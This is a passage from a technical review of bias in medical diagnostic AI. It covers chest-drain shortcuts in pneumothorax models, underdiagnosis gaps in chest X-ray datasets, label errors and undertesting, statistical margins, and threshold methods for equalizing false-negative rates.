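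The researchers also cropped the bottom two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. When they trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. Cropping is a crude test because it also removes the lower part of the lungs, but together with the reversal it makes breast tissue an unlikely main cause.

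*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models performed better on men's X-rays in three collections, including both that Weng and colleagues used. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reversal, because models can do better on men overall but better on women for some diseases.

A more convincing explanation came from Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*. They grouped X-rays that a model represented in similar ways, then looked at what distinguished the groups on which it did best and worst. For pneumothorax, the answer was chest drains. A drain is a tube that lets the trapped air out, and it is the standard treatment. The models gave higher scores to X-rays that showed one, whether or not the patient had pneumothorax at the time. Drains were not equally common in men and women:

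| X-rays showing a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, patients with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, patients with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, patients without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures fit the reversal. In the NIH data, drains helped models identify more of the sick men than of the sick women, so models looked better on men. Models looked worse on men in CheXpert because drains raised the scores of more men who did not have pneumothorax. When Olesen and colleagues equalized the share of drains between the sexes in the CheXpert test images, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. The explanation for NIH is less certain because they had no drain labels for NIH patients without pneumothorax. In addition, non-experts supplied many of the drain labels.

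Using the same method, the researchers found a similar problem with atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The model seems to have treated heart monitor cables as a sign of disease. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images the researchers checked from the group where the model performed worst and 10% of those from the group where it performed best. Among patients with atelectasis, cables appeared in 50% of the images checked from the worst group and 99% of those from the best.

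Patients with a chest drain have already been diagnosed, so a classifier meant to find *undiagnosed* pneumothorax would rarely be used on them. Their X-rays therefore make the sample unrepresentative for that purpose, even if every label is right. Much of the gap that looked anatomical apparently came from differences in who had already been treated. Breast tissue may still make some diseases harder to see, but the pneumothorax gap is poor evidence for that.

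### When balancing the training data helps

Larrazabal and colleagues found a strong effect of sex balance, but other researchers have found little or none. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They trained image and text models on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source.

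The researchers traced the difference to the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from an image before making its decision. If sick people in two groups have similar representations, and healthy people do too, the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for models in which only the final step changes. Let ε be the largest difference between the groups in how often any set of representations occurs among people with the same diagnosis. Changing the mix of groups in the training data can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy.

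When researchers adapted two large radiology models, each trained on over a million images, balancing the new data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average accuracy within groups by two or three percentage points. The effects are modest and most of the evidence is correlational, but when the researchers deliberately trained a model to represent groups more similarly, it also became less sensitive to the mix of groups in its training data.

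For *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets from a pool of 35,884 images, varying the proportions of men and women or of older and younger patients. Gaps between the sexes arose mainly from imbalance in the data, but gaps between age groups did not. The models did best on younger patients under every mix, even when older patients predominated. This result would be expected if malignant lesions are harder to tell from benign ones in older skin, but the experiment can't rule out other causes, such as less reliable labels.

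Balancing training data by race can be equally ineffective. Lotfinia and colleagues compared 78 pairs of chest X-ray models that differed in whether their initial training data was balanced by race. The racial gap in false-positive rates changed significantly in only 15 pairs, growing in seven and shrinking in eight.

Sometimes a group even benefits from having less of its own data. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues replaced some of the men's brain scans in the training data with women's, and performance improved slightly for both sexes. Their explanation is that one group's records may be less noisy. If the same rule suits everyone, a model learns more from one group's clean examples than from the other's noisy ones. Raumanns and colleagues note that the model in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* did markedly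 better on women despite training on equal numbers of each sex, which fits this explanation.

### Learning curves

If the gap in front of a developer could be mostly irreducible or mostly a shortage of data, the obvious test is to add data and watch. A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training records, n. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve to each group, of the form

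error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of records grows. The error approaches the second term, δ, but never falls below it. The difference between two groups' values of δ estimates the gap that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

Suppose that the miss rate is 20% + 3/√n in a group with n = 10,000 records, and 30% + 3/√n in a group with n = 900. The miss rates are 23% and 40%, a gap of 17 points. Quadrupling the records in both groups would reduce the gap to 13.5 points. Further increases in the same proportion would bring the gap closer to 10 points, the difference between the 20% and 30% floors, but never below it.

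Chen and colleagues applied the method to census data on 32,561 Americans, predicting who earned over $50,000 a year. Their model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, wrongly classifying them as low earners. The gap in false-negative rates shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Based on the fitted curves, they projected that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The projected gap in false-positive rates was about 8 points, almost the same as the model's existing gap, so more data seemed unlikely to reduce it.

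The same data show that how hard a group is to classify overall is a poor guide to its miss rate. Men's incomes were harder to predict: by one estimate, even the best possible classifier would get 10 to 19% of men wrong but only 4 to 7% of women. Yet the model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. High incomes were much rarer among women, so a larger share of the women who had them probably scored below the threshold.

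Chen and colleagues also found that the gap was wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories might help.

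The results differed for other tasks. A model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews had a squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The fitted floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that more reviews could eliminate the gap. Another model predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, and its error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30% across ethnic groups. Its curves suggested that more records would not help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

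These projections deserve caution. The floor is irreducible only for the kind of model that produced the curve, because it includes any error from poor fit that unlimited data would not remove. For example, a straight-line model of a curved boundary will level off, but a more flexible model might reach a lower error. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) adds that mislabeled records are likely to raise the floor. None of the learning curves in that study's real applications had reached its floor, so estimating one requires extrapolation.

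Chen and colleagues tested extrapolation on a dataset they invented, with known floors of 0.0003 for one group and 0.007 for the other, and found it hard to recover these values from the early part of the curves. The income result is also uncertain because the margins of error on the two false-negative rates were 2.6 and 6.4 points, so the projected remainder of 4 points is a rough figure at best.

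Learning curves may also depart from the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) examined curves for a wide range of methods on 265 datasets. About 14% departed significantly from that pattern, and formulas fitted those curves less well. The share was only 3% for random forests, the method behind the income result, but 28% for a simple type of neural network. Chen and colleagues prove that even two curves that follow the pattern can cross twice, so a gap can close at one sample size and reopen at a larger one.

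Petersen and colleagues stress that the method also depends on correct labels. If doctors often record sick women as healthy, and the test data contain the same mistakes, those mistakes alone may make the women's curve level off at a higher floor. A developer would then conclude that the disease is harder to detect in women, and collecting more of the same records would seem to confirm it.

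## Gaps measured in diagnostic AI, and whether the labels were sound

Few researchers who have compared missed cases between groups could check whether their labels were right. Much of the evidence comes from large public collections of chest X-rays, where most labels come from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three of these collections, separately and combined: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and the smaller NIH collection. The models received only the images, not the patients' sex, age or race.

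The researchers measured missed disease with a label called "no finding", which applies to an image with no positive label for any listed disease. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of images with at least one listed disease that the model marks "no finding". This is a false-negative rate for disease in general, although they call it a false-positive rate because they treat "no finding" as the positive result.

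In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often made things worse. The models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women, for instance. The other collections recorded only sex and age, and the pattern varied:

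| Collection | Sex with more missed disease | Age group with most missed disease |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 |
| NIH | Men | Over 80 |
| All three combined | Women | Under 20 |

The difference between the sexes in CheXpert was slight, according to the supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues. The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying.

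The groups with the most missed disease generally had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively marking these groups as healthy, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error. Yet a "no finding" result was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. They attributed this to differences in how common disease was in each group.

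A group's mix of diseases also affects its miss rate. Patients whose disease the models missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion, and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. Suppose a model misses 40% of lesions and 10% of fluid cases in every group. It will miss 16% of sick patients in a group where a fifth have lesions and the rest have fluid, but 25% in a group where half have each.

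### The dispute over the cause

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that ordinary differences between the groups could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of images of White women over 40 and 9% of images of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the shares were 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. A single threshold is likely to produce different error rates in groups that differ this much.

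An invented example shows how miss rates can differ between groups even when the labels are correct and the scores are exact. Suppose a model marks an image "no finding" if the patient has at least a 30% chance of being healthy. Among 1,000 older patients, 100 have a 50% chance of being healthy and 900 have a 4% chance. Among 1,000 younger patients, 250 have a 50% chance and 750 have a 4% chance.

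| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 86 | 155 |
| Sick | 914 | 845 |
| Sick but marked "no finding" | 50 (5.5% of the sick) | 125 (14.8%) |
| Healthy but not marked "no finding" | 36 (42% of the healthy) | 30 (19%) |

The model misses disease in younger patients almost three times as often and gives them fewer false alarms. More missed cases and fewer false alarms in a group therefore can't show that a model has learned to underdiagnose that group. This explanation fits the age gaps best, because the share of healthy images differed more by age than by race.

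Bernhardt and colleagues also questioned the labels. When radiologists checked some of CheXpert's labels, the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so this score could mean that the software found 76% of the clear images and that 76% of its "no finding" labels were right. If radiologists had also overlooked more disease in some groups, the mistakes in their reports would also appear in the labels.

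Because the images were split randomly into training and test sets, any systematic errors in the training labels will also be in the test labels. Researchers therefore can't use the test labels to show that a model learned to underdiagnose from faulty training labels. That would require correct test labels, but if the test labels are correct, the training labels are too.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also criticized the study in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agreed with their critics about prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the labeling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must deal with before using such models in clinics. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since the original study had already warned that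 both doctors and the labeling software might have biased its labels. They differ mainly over whether the gaps show models *amplifying* those biases. The critics have the better argument on that point, because although the gaps are real relative to the recorded labels, the study can't separate the effects of bad labels from those of prevalence, disease mix and harder detection.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report a racial gap in the opposite direction. Their model, trained to detect an enlarged heart in a more fully annotated version of CheXpert, missed 40% of cases in Black patients (±6 points) and 57% in White patients (±2 points). It also raised more false alarms for Black patients (11% against 6%), while the AUCs were almost identical (0.86 and 0.85). The accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of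 Black patients' images had a positive label, compared with about a seventh of White patients'. A group with more recorded disease tends to get higher scores, which would produce fewer misses and more false alarms.

Bissoto and colleagues also used software to sort the images into 15 clusters without demographic data. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, compared with 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded characteristics such as sex, race and other illnesses. The clusters often reflected how the technician had taken the image or whether it showed a medical device. An audit limited to sex, age and race would have missed most of this variation.

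### Vision-language models and radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero with radiologists reading the same X-rays to see whether human readers have the same gaps. CheXzero is a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. The text in this case is radiology reports, so training needs no separate disease labels, but omissions in the reports can still affect what the model learns.

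Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on 666 CheXpert images that had been labeled by radiologists instead of software and read separately by three other radiologists. CheXzero ranked the images about as well as the three radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.92 for a widened central chest area, 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for lung opacity. But at the researchers' chosen threshold, its false-negative rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The largest differences tended to be between groups defined by both sex and race. In MIMIC-CXR, which did not allow a comparison with radiologists, underdiagnosis rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

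This is better evidence than the 2021 study's. If a disease were harder to see in one group, the radiologists should have missed it more often in that group too, so at least part of the model's gap was probably avoidable. But other radiologists supplied the correct answers from the same images, which favors the radiologists in the comparison, since a mistake that most radiologists make would count as correct. Checking against CT scans or later diagnoses might have revealed gaps in the human readings as well. The size of the model's gap also depends on the threshold, and the researchers chose one that weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, which rarely suits screening.

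The statistics are less convincing, because Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these comparisons, which seems impossible for so few patients. They probably drew 1,000 random resamples of the images and treated each one as a separate observation. Drawing more resamples shrinks p-values calculated this way, even with no additional patients.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, chose test images so that every group had the same disease mix. For each combination of sex and age band (three bands), they took 72 NIH images with each of seven findings and 72 without it, 6,048 in all. They then asked five vision-language models whether each image showed the finding. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no gap by sex or age, although they had a good chance of detecting a difference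 of about 5 points.

That is reassuring about disease mix, but some models may have equal miss rates only because they miss nearly every case. Two didn't detect any of the 432 cases of pneumothorax, and a third answered "no" to almost every question. Another limitation is that the labels came from reports. Kale and Bajwa repeated the pneumothorax test on a collection with better labels, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, but it doesn't record age or sex, so they couldn't compare miss rates across those groups.

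### Rare findings below the threshold

Models are especially likely to miss rare findings. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR and on MIMIC-CXR. In VinDr-CXR, a standard model missed 67% of cases of the five rarest findings. The miss rate was 71% in the worse-off sex and 82% in the worst-off age group. In MIMIC-CXR, a standard model missed 86% of cases of the 13 rarest findings, and 96% in the worst-off racial group.

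These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Pham and colleagues lowered one model's thresholds for rare findings, as long as at least 5% of the flags were expected to be correct. In VinDr-CXR, the false-negative rate for rare findings fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of flags rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, the same change reduced the rate from 87% to 74% and tripled the number of flags. Different training methods had less consistent effects.

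Lowering the thresholds also reduced the false-negative rate for the worse-off sex in VinDr-CXR from 51% to 16%. That is below the 27% rate for all patients, although the worse-off group's rate would normally be at least as high as the overall rate. Only 49% of the test images have a usable record of the patient's sex, so many of the remaining missed cases were probably in patients without one.

Radiologists labeled the VinDr-CXR images, which is an advantage over MIMIC-CXR, where the labels come from reports. But the missing sex and age records are a serious weakness, because the patients with this information recorded may not be typical of the rest.

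### Labels from follow-up and biopsy

Labels are more trustworthy when everyone gets the same examinations over time. The Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study enrolled people who had raised eye pressure but not glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and examined them regularly for years. Their diagnoses therefore depended much less on whether a doctor happened to suspect the disease.

*Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) describes a glaucoma model built on data from that trial. The model still erred more often for women and people under 60, including by missing cases. Biased record-keeping is a less plausible explanation here than in the chest X-ray studies, but good labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the gap came from lower risk, harder detection or too few examples. The study also used only this dataset, and volunteers with raised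 eye pressure don't represent everyone who might attend glaucoma screening.

Biopsies are another source of good labels in breast screening, because they can settle whether a woman has cancer. But doctors mostly biopsy women whom screening has already flagged. The software in the MASAI trial did much worse on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so a comparison of groups that leaves out those cancers can be badly wrong.

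Suppose two groups of women each have 100 cancers. Screening finds 80 in one group and 50 in the other, perhaps because denser breast tissue hides more of them. The software flags 90% of the cancers that screening found and 40% of those it missed. Its false-negative rate is 10% in both groups if we count only the cancers that screening found, but 20% in the first group and 35% in the second if we count all of them. The biopsies were accurate, but they don't reveal this gap because the women whose cancers screening missed never had one.

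### Patients whom nobody tested

Medical records often contain the same problem in a less obvious form. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers commonly treat untested patients as healthy, for example when building models to predict sepsis or infections caught in hospital. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else, and most patients may not have had the test.

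Suppose doctors test everyone in group A but only the 1,000 higher-risk people in group B. B's records then contain 230 cases instead of 500, because the 270 undiagnosed people among the other 9,000 are recorded as healthy. The classifier flags all 230 recorded cases, so its measured false-negative rate in B is 0%, although the true rate is 54%. In A, both rates are 18%. An auditor using these records would wrongly conclude that the classifier misses a smaller share of cases in B than in A.

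A new model trained on these records would give B's lower-risk members a score of 0% instead of 3%. Doctors who relied on it would have even less reason to test them, and the next set of records would contain the same error.

Chang and colleagues distinguish a difference in testing rates from undertesting, which means that one group gets fewer tests than another *at the same level of risk*. They then worked out when undertesting makes a model rank patients less well in one group than in another:

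- If both groups have the same range of measurements, and the measurements imply the same risk in each, no gap appears. The model can't treat the groups differently.
- If one group tends to have higher-risk measurements, undertesting that group opens a gap. In simulations, undertesting the *lower-risk* group changed little, with an AUC gap of at most 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss.
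- If the same measurements imply different risks, a gap can appear unless doctors choose whom to test in the same order as their true risk. Missed cases then come from the bottom of the ranking, which leaves the ranking itself intact.

These results are about ranking, so they don't cover cases that a model misses because its scores for a group are all too low.

Chang and colleagues also compared 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove undertesting, since the two groups may have needed different tests. A later study, which TechTarget described, partly addressed this by matching emergency patients in Boston and Michigan on sex, age, symptoms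 and urgency. White patients still received tests at a 4.5% higher rate.

If doctors ordered fewer chest X-rays for Black patients, that would affect the sample as well as the labels. MIMIC-CXR includes only people who had an X-ray ordered by a doctor, so it may not represent the sick people an expanded screening program would reach.

### Label errors that leave no visible gap

Errors in the records can go unnoticed even when doctors test everyone. Suppose doctors examine all 10,000 members of B but overlook a random 60% of the sick. The recorded risk of the 1,000 higher-risk people falls from 23% to 9.2%, just below the 10% threshold. A model that learns from these records flags nobody in B and misses all 500 cases.

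In tests on similar records, the scores would look calibrated, and the disease would seem to affect only 2% of B instead of the true 5%. A developer might reasonably attribute B's missed cases to its low risk, and Pfohl and colleagues' weighted comparison would support that conclusion. A model with the correct scores would look worse, because it would appear to overstate B's risk by a factor of 2.5. To find the error, someone would have to re-examine patients or obtain a better record of who was sick.

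Whether such errors produce a gap at all depends partly on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain this with a simple sum. Given an image x, a well-trained model's score is approximately

score(x) = sum over groups of [probability that the patient belongs to the group, given x] × [recorded risk for that image in that group]

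Suppose patients with a certain image have a 12% risk of disease in each of two equally large groups, but doctors overlook 40% of the sick in one group. The recorded risk is then 7.2% in that group and 12% in the other. If the model can identify a patient's group from the image, it learns both figures, and at a 10% threshold it misses only the mislabeled group's cases. If it can't, it gives everyone the average risk of 9.6%, which is below the threshold, and misses the cases in both groups. The false-negative rates are then equal, so a fairness check that compares them won't detect the problem.

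Smaller errors can have the opposite effect. If doctors overlook only a quarter of the sick in the mislabeled group, its recorded risk is 9% and the average across both groups is 10.5%. A model that can't tell the groups apart then flags everyone with that image, because the other group's correct labels make up for the faulty ones.

Jones and colleagues measured how well models could identify a patient's group from different types of medical images. For sex, the AUC ranged from 0.64 with retinal photographs to 0.99 with chest X-rays. Race was also easy to identify from chest X-rays, with AUCs of about 0.94 and 0.95. In the relabeling experiment that Jones and Glocker later described, accuracy fell significantly only where the AUC for identifying the group was above 0.9. When the researchers mislabeled women in MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for men fell too, perhaps because the model had learned separate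 rules for men and women, with fewer examples for each.

In chest X-rays, underdiagnosis by doctors is therefore likely to show up as a gap, as long as the test labels are correct. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero's internal representations also contain a lot of information about sex, age and race, and suggest this may help explain its gaps. That remains a hypothesis, since a model can contain such information without using it to diagnose disease.

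*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, classified 38% of the bias problems it found in the literature as unrepresentative data and 19% as faulty labels. These percentages describe the problems researchers reported and don't establish what caused the gaps. Label errors may be more common than reported, because ordinary tests often fail to reveal them.

### How many cases a gap rests on

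Even with perfect labels, a measured gap may be due to chance. If a classifier misses a share f of n sick people, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) / n)

Only sick people count toward n, so a large screening program may say little about a small group. This table assumes a false-negative rate of 20% and six cancers per 1,000 women screened, close to the rate in MASAI:

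| Cases in the group | Women screened | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5,000 | 14 points |
| 100 | 17,000 | 8 points |
| 250 | 42,000 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 167,000 | 2.5 points |

With 30 cases, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 34%. A difference between two groups is even more uncertain. If the measured rates are 20% and 35% in two groups of 30 cases each, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of 22 points.

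Many published gaps rest on case counts as small as those in the VinDr-CXR test set, which contains just 56 cases of the five rarest findings. When Pham and colleagues lowered the thresholds, missed calcification cases fell from 17 of 19 to 3, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. Missed cases of interstitial lung disease, a scarring or inflammation of the lungs, fell from 6 of 16 to none, but a model that misses none of 16 cases could still have a true false-negative rate of nearly 20%. Many of the groups had five cases or fewer once the researchers divided the cases by sex or age. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and publish the case counts.

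Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection. The false-negative rates of men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them. But some of the findings had barely 100 cases. With 50 cases in each sex and a true false-negative rate of 20% in both, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

The largest difference between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which had 102 cases. The reported 95% interval, 22.5 to 26.0 points, is too narrow to be plausible. If half of the cases were in women, the margin of error would be at least 12 points, not about 2. Chance also tends to exaggerate the largest of 48 gaps. Age gaps were wider, exceeding 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, so chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern. It could still explain extreme cases, such as the 100-point gap for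 breathing tubes in the neck. Such tubes appeared in 163 images, and patients aged 18 to 40 make up less than a tenth of the whole collection.

Confidence intervals can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited sample of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points, tested it on the same patients each time, and calculated their intervals from the five sets of results. Those intervals show only how much the result varies with training. The omission matters little for groups with thousands of images, but the figure for patients over 80 in the NIH collection rested on 37 images, which would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if the rate were 20%.

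## How training is constrained to equalize false-negative rates

If a classifier misses a larger share of sick patients in one group than in another, a developer can equalize the shares by keeping the model unchanged and setting a separate threshold for each group, or by changing the training so that some errors count for more than others. Either way, the developer first has to decide which rates should be equal.

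### Equal opportunity and similar demands

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define two requirements. Equalized odds means that among people with the same true condition, the classifier is equally likely to flag members of either group:

P(flagged | sick, group 1) = P(flagged | sick, group 2)

P(flagged | healthy, group 1) = P(flagged | healthy, group 2)

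Equal opportunity keeps only the first line. It makes sensitivity equal, and therefore false-negative rates too, but lets false-positive rates differ.

The name "equal opportunity" comes from examples such as lending, where people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. In screening, the opportunity is the follow-up test, and sick people should have an equal chance of getting it. Corbett-Davies and Goel, however, apply the term to equal false-positive rates, perhaps because their main example is detention before trial, where the people with most to lose are those who would not reoffend.

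Equal opportunity differs from equal selection rates (demographic parity), which means flagging the same share of each group. The classifier for groups A and B already flags equal shares, yet it misses 18% of A's cases and 54% of B's. Hardt and colleagues also object that requiring equal selection rates would rule out a perfect classifier whenever prevalence differs between groups, since a perfect classifier flags exactly the people who are sick.

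A developer might instead try to protect the worst-off group by minimizing the highest group error. By that standard, false-negative rates of 10% and 19% are better than 20% and 20%, although only the second pair satisfies equal opportunity.

A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity by flagging everybody or nobody. Developers therefore look for the classifier that performs best overall among those whose false-negative rates are equal across groups, or differ by no more than a small tolerance.

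### Adjusting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues start from a model trained in the usual way. The developer scores patients whose diagnoses and group membership are on record, then calculates each group's error rates at every possible threshold. For any target false-negative rate, the developer can then look up the threshold that produces it in each group. Finally, the developer adds up the harm from missed cases and false alarms at each target and chooses the target with the smallest total.

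This works well when scores vary continuously, but 9,000 people in group B share a score of 3%. To bring B's false-negative rate down to A's 18%, the classifier would have to find 180 of the 270 cases among them. A threshold flags either all 9,000 or none, so reaching 18% requires flagging 6,000 of them at random.

Equalized odds often needs randomness even when scores vary continuously, because one threshold per group has to set two error rates. To match B's current false-negative rate of 54% and false-positive rate of 8.1%, the classifier would have to flag a random 55% of A's higher-risk members and a random 5% of its lower-risk members. It would pass over 450 people with a 41% risk and flag 450 with a 1% risk. Equalized odds limits every group to the error rates achievable for the worst-served group, which Hardt and colleagues see as an incentive to build models that predict well for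 everyone.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes randomized adjustment as still a standard tool. But like every method below, it equalizes *recorded* rates. In the earlier example where doctors tested only B's higher-risk members, the records omitted all of B's missed cases, so equalizing the recorded rates would favor A.

### Deriving the best thresholds

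If the scores are accurate, a developer who wants equal opportunity can derive the best thresholds from the average net benefit of flagging a person. For a person with risk r, this is r × benefit − (1 − r) × harm. Dividing by (benefit + harm) gives r − t, where t is the usual threshold.

Now suppose that group 1 has the lower sensitivity. Let p be a group's share of the population and π its prevalence, so that among N people screened, the group has N × p × π cases. Flagging one of its members with risk r raises its sensitivity by r / (N × p × π) on average. To push the groups together, the developer rewards sensitivity gained in group 1 and charges the same price, λ, for sensitivity gained in group 2. Flagging a person is then worth

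group 1: r − t + λ × r / (pπ)

group 2: r − t − λ × r / (pπ)

using the p and π of the person's own group. Setting each line to zero gives the thresholds:

group 1: t / (1 + λ/(pπ))

group 2: t / (1 − λ/(pπ))

At λ = 0, both groups have the ordinary threshold. The developer raises λ until the sensitivities match. The rewards and charges cancel out for any classifier with equal sensitivities, so the one with the highest adjusted total also has the highest unadjusted total among such classifiers.

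Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that group thresholds are optimal for several such constraints, including when the two kinds of error have different costs. They also show that the classifier must randomize if many people score exactly at a threshold. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) give the formula for t = 50% in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* and find λ by bisection. They try the middle of the possible range, check whether the remaining gap is too large or too small, discard half the range, and repeat.

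For A and B, each group's p × π is 0.5 × 5%, or 2.5%. The false-negative rates become equal when λ is about 1.9%, which makes λ/(pπ) about 0.76. B's threshold falls from 10% to 5.7%, but no one else in B is flagged because nobody there has a score between those figures. A's threshold rises to 41%, which equals the score of its 1,000 higher-risk members, and the classifier flags 561 of them at random. It now finds 230 of the 500 cases in each group, so both false-negative rates are 54%. This is the best way to satisfy equal opportunity here, although it misses more of A's cases and finds no more of B's.

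In the diabetes data, risk varies continuously, so changing either group's threshold changes who gets tested. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that replacing the single threshold of 1.5% with 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both false-negative rates 0.7%. The rate for White patients would fall from 1.7%, and the rate for Asian patients would rise from under 0.1%.

They offer this pair of thresholds as an example, but it's probably not the optimal pair. By the formula, lowering the threshold from 1.5% to 0.9% for White patients implies that λ/(pπ) is 0.67 for them, while raising it from 1.5% to 2.5% for Asian patients implies 0.4. λ is the same for both groups, so the pair would be optimal only if the people screened included about 1.67 times as many Asian as White people with diabetes. The United States has far more White than Asian people with diabetes, so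 the best White threshold would be closer to 1.5% and the best Asian threshold above 2.5%, with a shared false-negative rate somewhere between 0.7% and 1.7%.

One extra missed case raises the false-negative rate more in the group with fewer cases, so closing the gap there requires changing the predictions for fewer cases. That group's threshold therefore has to change more.

Searching directly for thresholds can give unstable results because real samples are limited. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose the error rates first and find the thresholds afterwards. For each group, they map every combination of false-negative and false-positive rates that the existing model can reach, including by picking at random between thresholds. They select one combination per group to minimize total harm while keeping the difference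 between groups within a chosen tolerance. For equal opportunity, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Finally, they mix thresholds within each group to produce the selected rates while changing as few of the model's original decisions as possible.

The same method can impose several constraints at once, such as nearly equal error rates and nearly equal predictive values. It needs the tolerance to do this because, by Chouldechova's equation, these rates generally can't all be exactly equal when prevalence differs between groups.

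### Penalizing the gap during training

Training software adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of its average error. A developer can add a second term:

total = loss + α × gap between the groups

The larger α is, the more error the model will accept in exchange for a smaller gap.

The false-negative rate itself doesn't work well as the second term. A tiny change to the model usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, such as the average of 1 − score among the sick. Sick people's scores average 33.8% in group A and 12.2% in group B, so the substitute rates are 66.2% and 87.8%. The gap between these rates is about 22 points, while the real gap at the 10% threshold is 36 points. A model can close the substitute gap and still have a different false-negative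 rate in each group at the threshold a clinic uses.

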